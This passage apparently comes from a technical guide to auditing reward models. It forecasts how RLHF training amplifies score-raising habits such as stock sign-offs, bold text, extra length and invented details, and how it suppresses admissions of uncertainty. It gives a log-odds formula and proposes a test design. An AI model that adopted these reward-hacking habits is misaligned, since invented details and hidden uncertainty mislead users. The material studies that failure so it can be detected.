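An auditor needs to run a new search for each new reward model. If each round also continues training the language model from its latest version, the probabilities of the extreme texts change too. A phrase that was 10 nats too rare in the first round may be common by the third, so the auditor should measure its probability under the latest version.

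### Which extremes to expect in the trained model

The extremes most likely to appear in a trained model are fluent patterns that the reference policy already produces and that raise the score of almost any answer. Stock closing phrases, bold text, extra length and invented details are good candidates. Long gibberish and fragments of code are unlikely unless the penalty for departing from the reference policy is very weak or absent, and even then training must be able to reach them from what the policy already produces.

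For a habit A that occurs in a share p of the reference policy's responses, the closed-form solution gives a forecast. If A adds the same amount R(A) to every score, then

log-odds of A after training = log-odds of A before training + R(A)/β,

where the log-odds of a share p are log[p/(1 − p)]. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, adding "Hope this helps!" to answers about Python raised the score by about 0.9 points. If 1% of answers ended with it before training, the forecast is 2.4% at β = 1, 5.8% at β = 0.5 and 99% at β = 0.1. The formula also works for features that lower the score. If 30% of answers admit uncertainty and doing so costs 1 point, the forecast at β = 0.5 is a fall to 5.5%. An auditor should therefore make forecasts from the bottom of the ranking as well as the top.

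There is little direct evidence that audited extremes predict later behavior. The sign-flip accident connects the lowest-scoring fluent text to what raters rejected, but nobody had searched that reward model beforehand. The over-optimized summaries came from training, not from a separate search. Bukharin and colleagues provide the closest evidence. A language model they overtrained rarely produced failures as bad as those their targeted search found, so most of the extremes from such a search may never appear in ordinary training. Yet retraining the reward model on the search's failures let later training run two to three times longer before quality fell, so those failures had something in common with the ones that ordinary training exploits.

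A proper test would record the predictions before training begins. The auditor would list perhaps 50 features from the extremes, measure p and R(A) for each on ordinary responses, and add some control features that have no effect on the score. After training, a program or a judge would count how often each feature appears in the new model's answers. Training a second time, against a reward model with some of the biases removed, would help show whether the reward caused the changes, since only the features favored by those biases should stop spreading.
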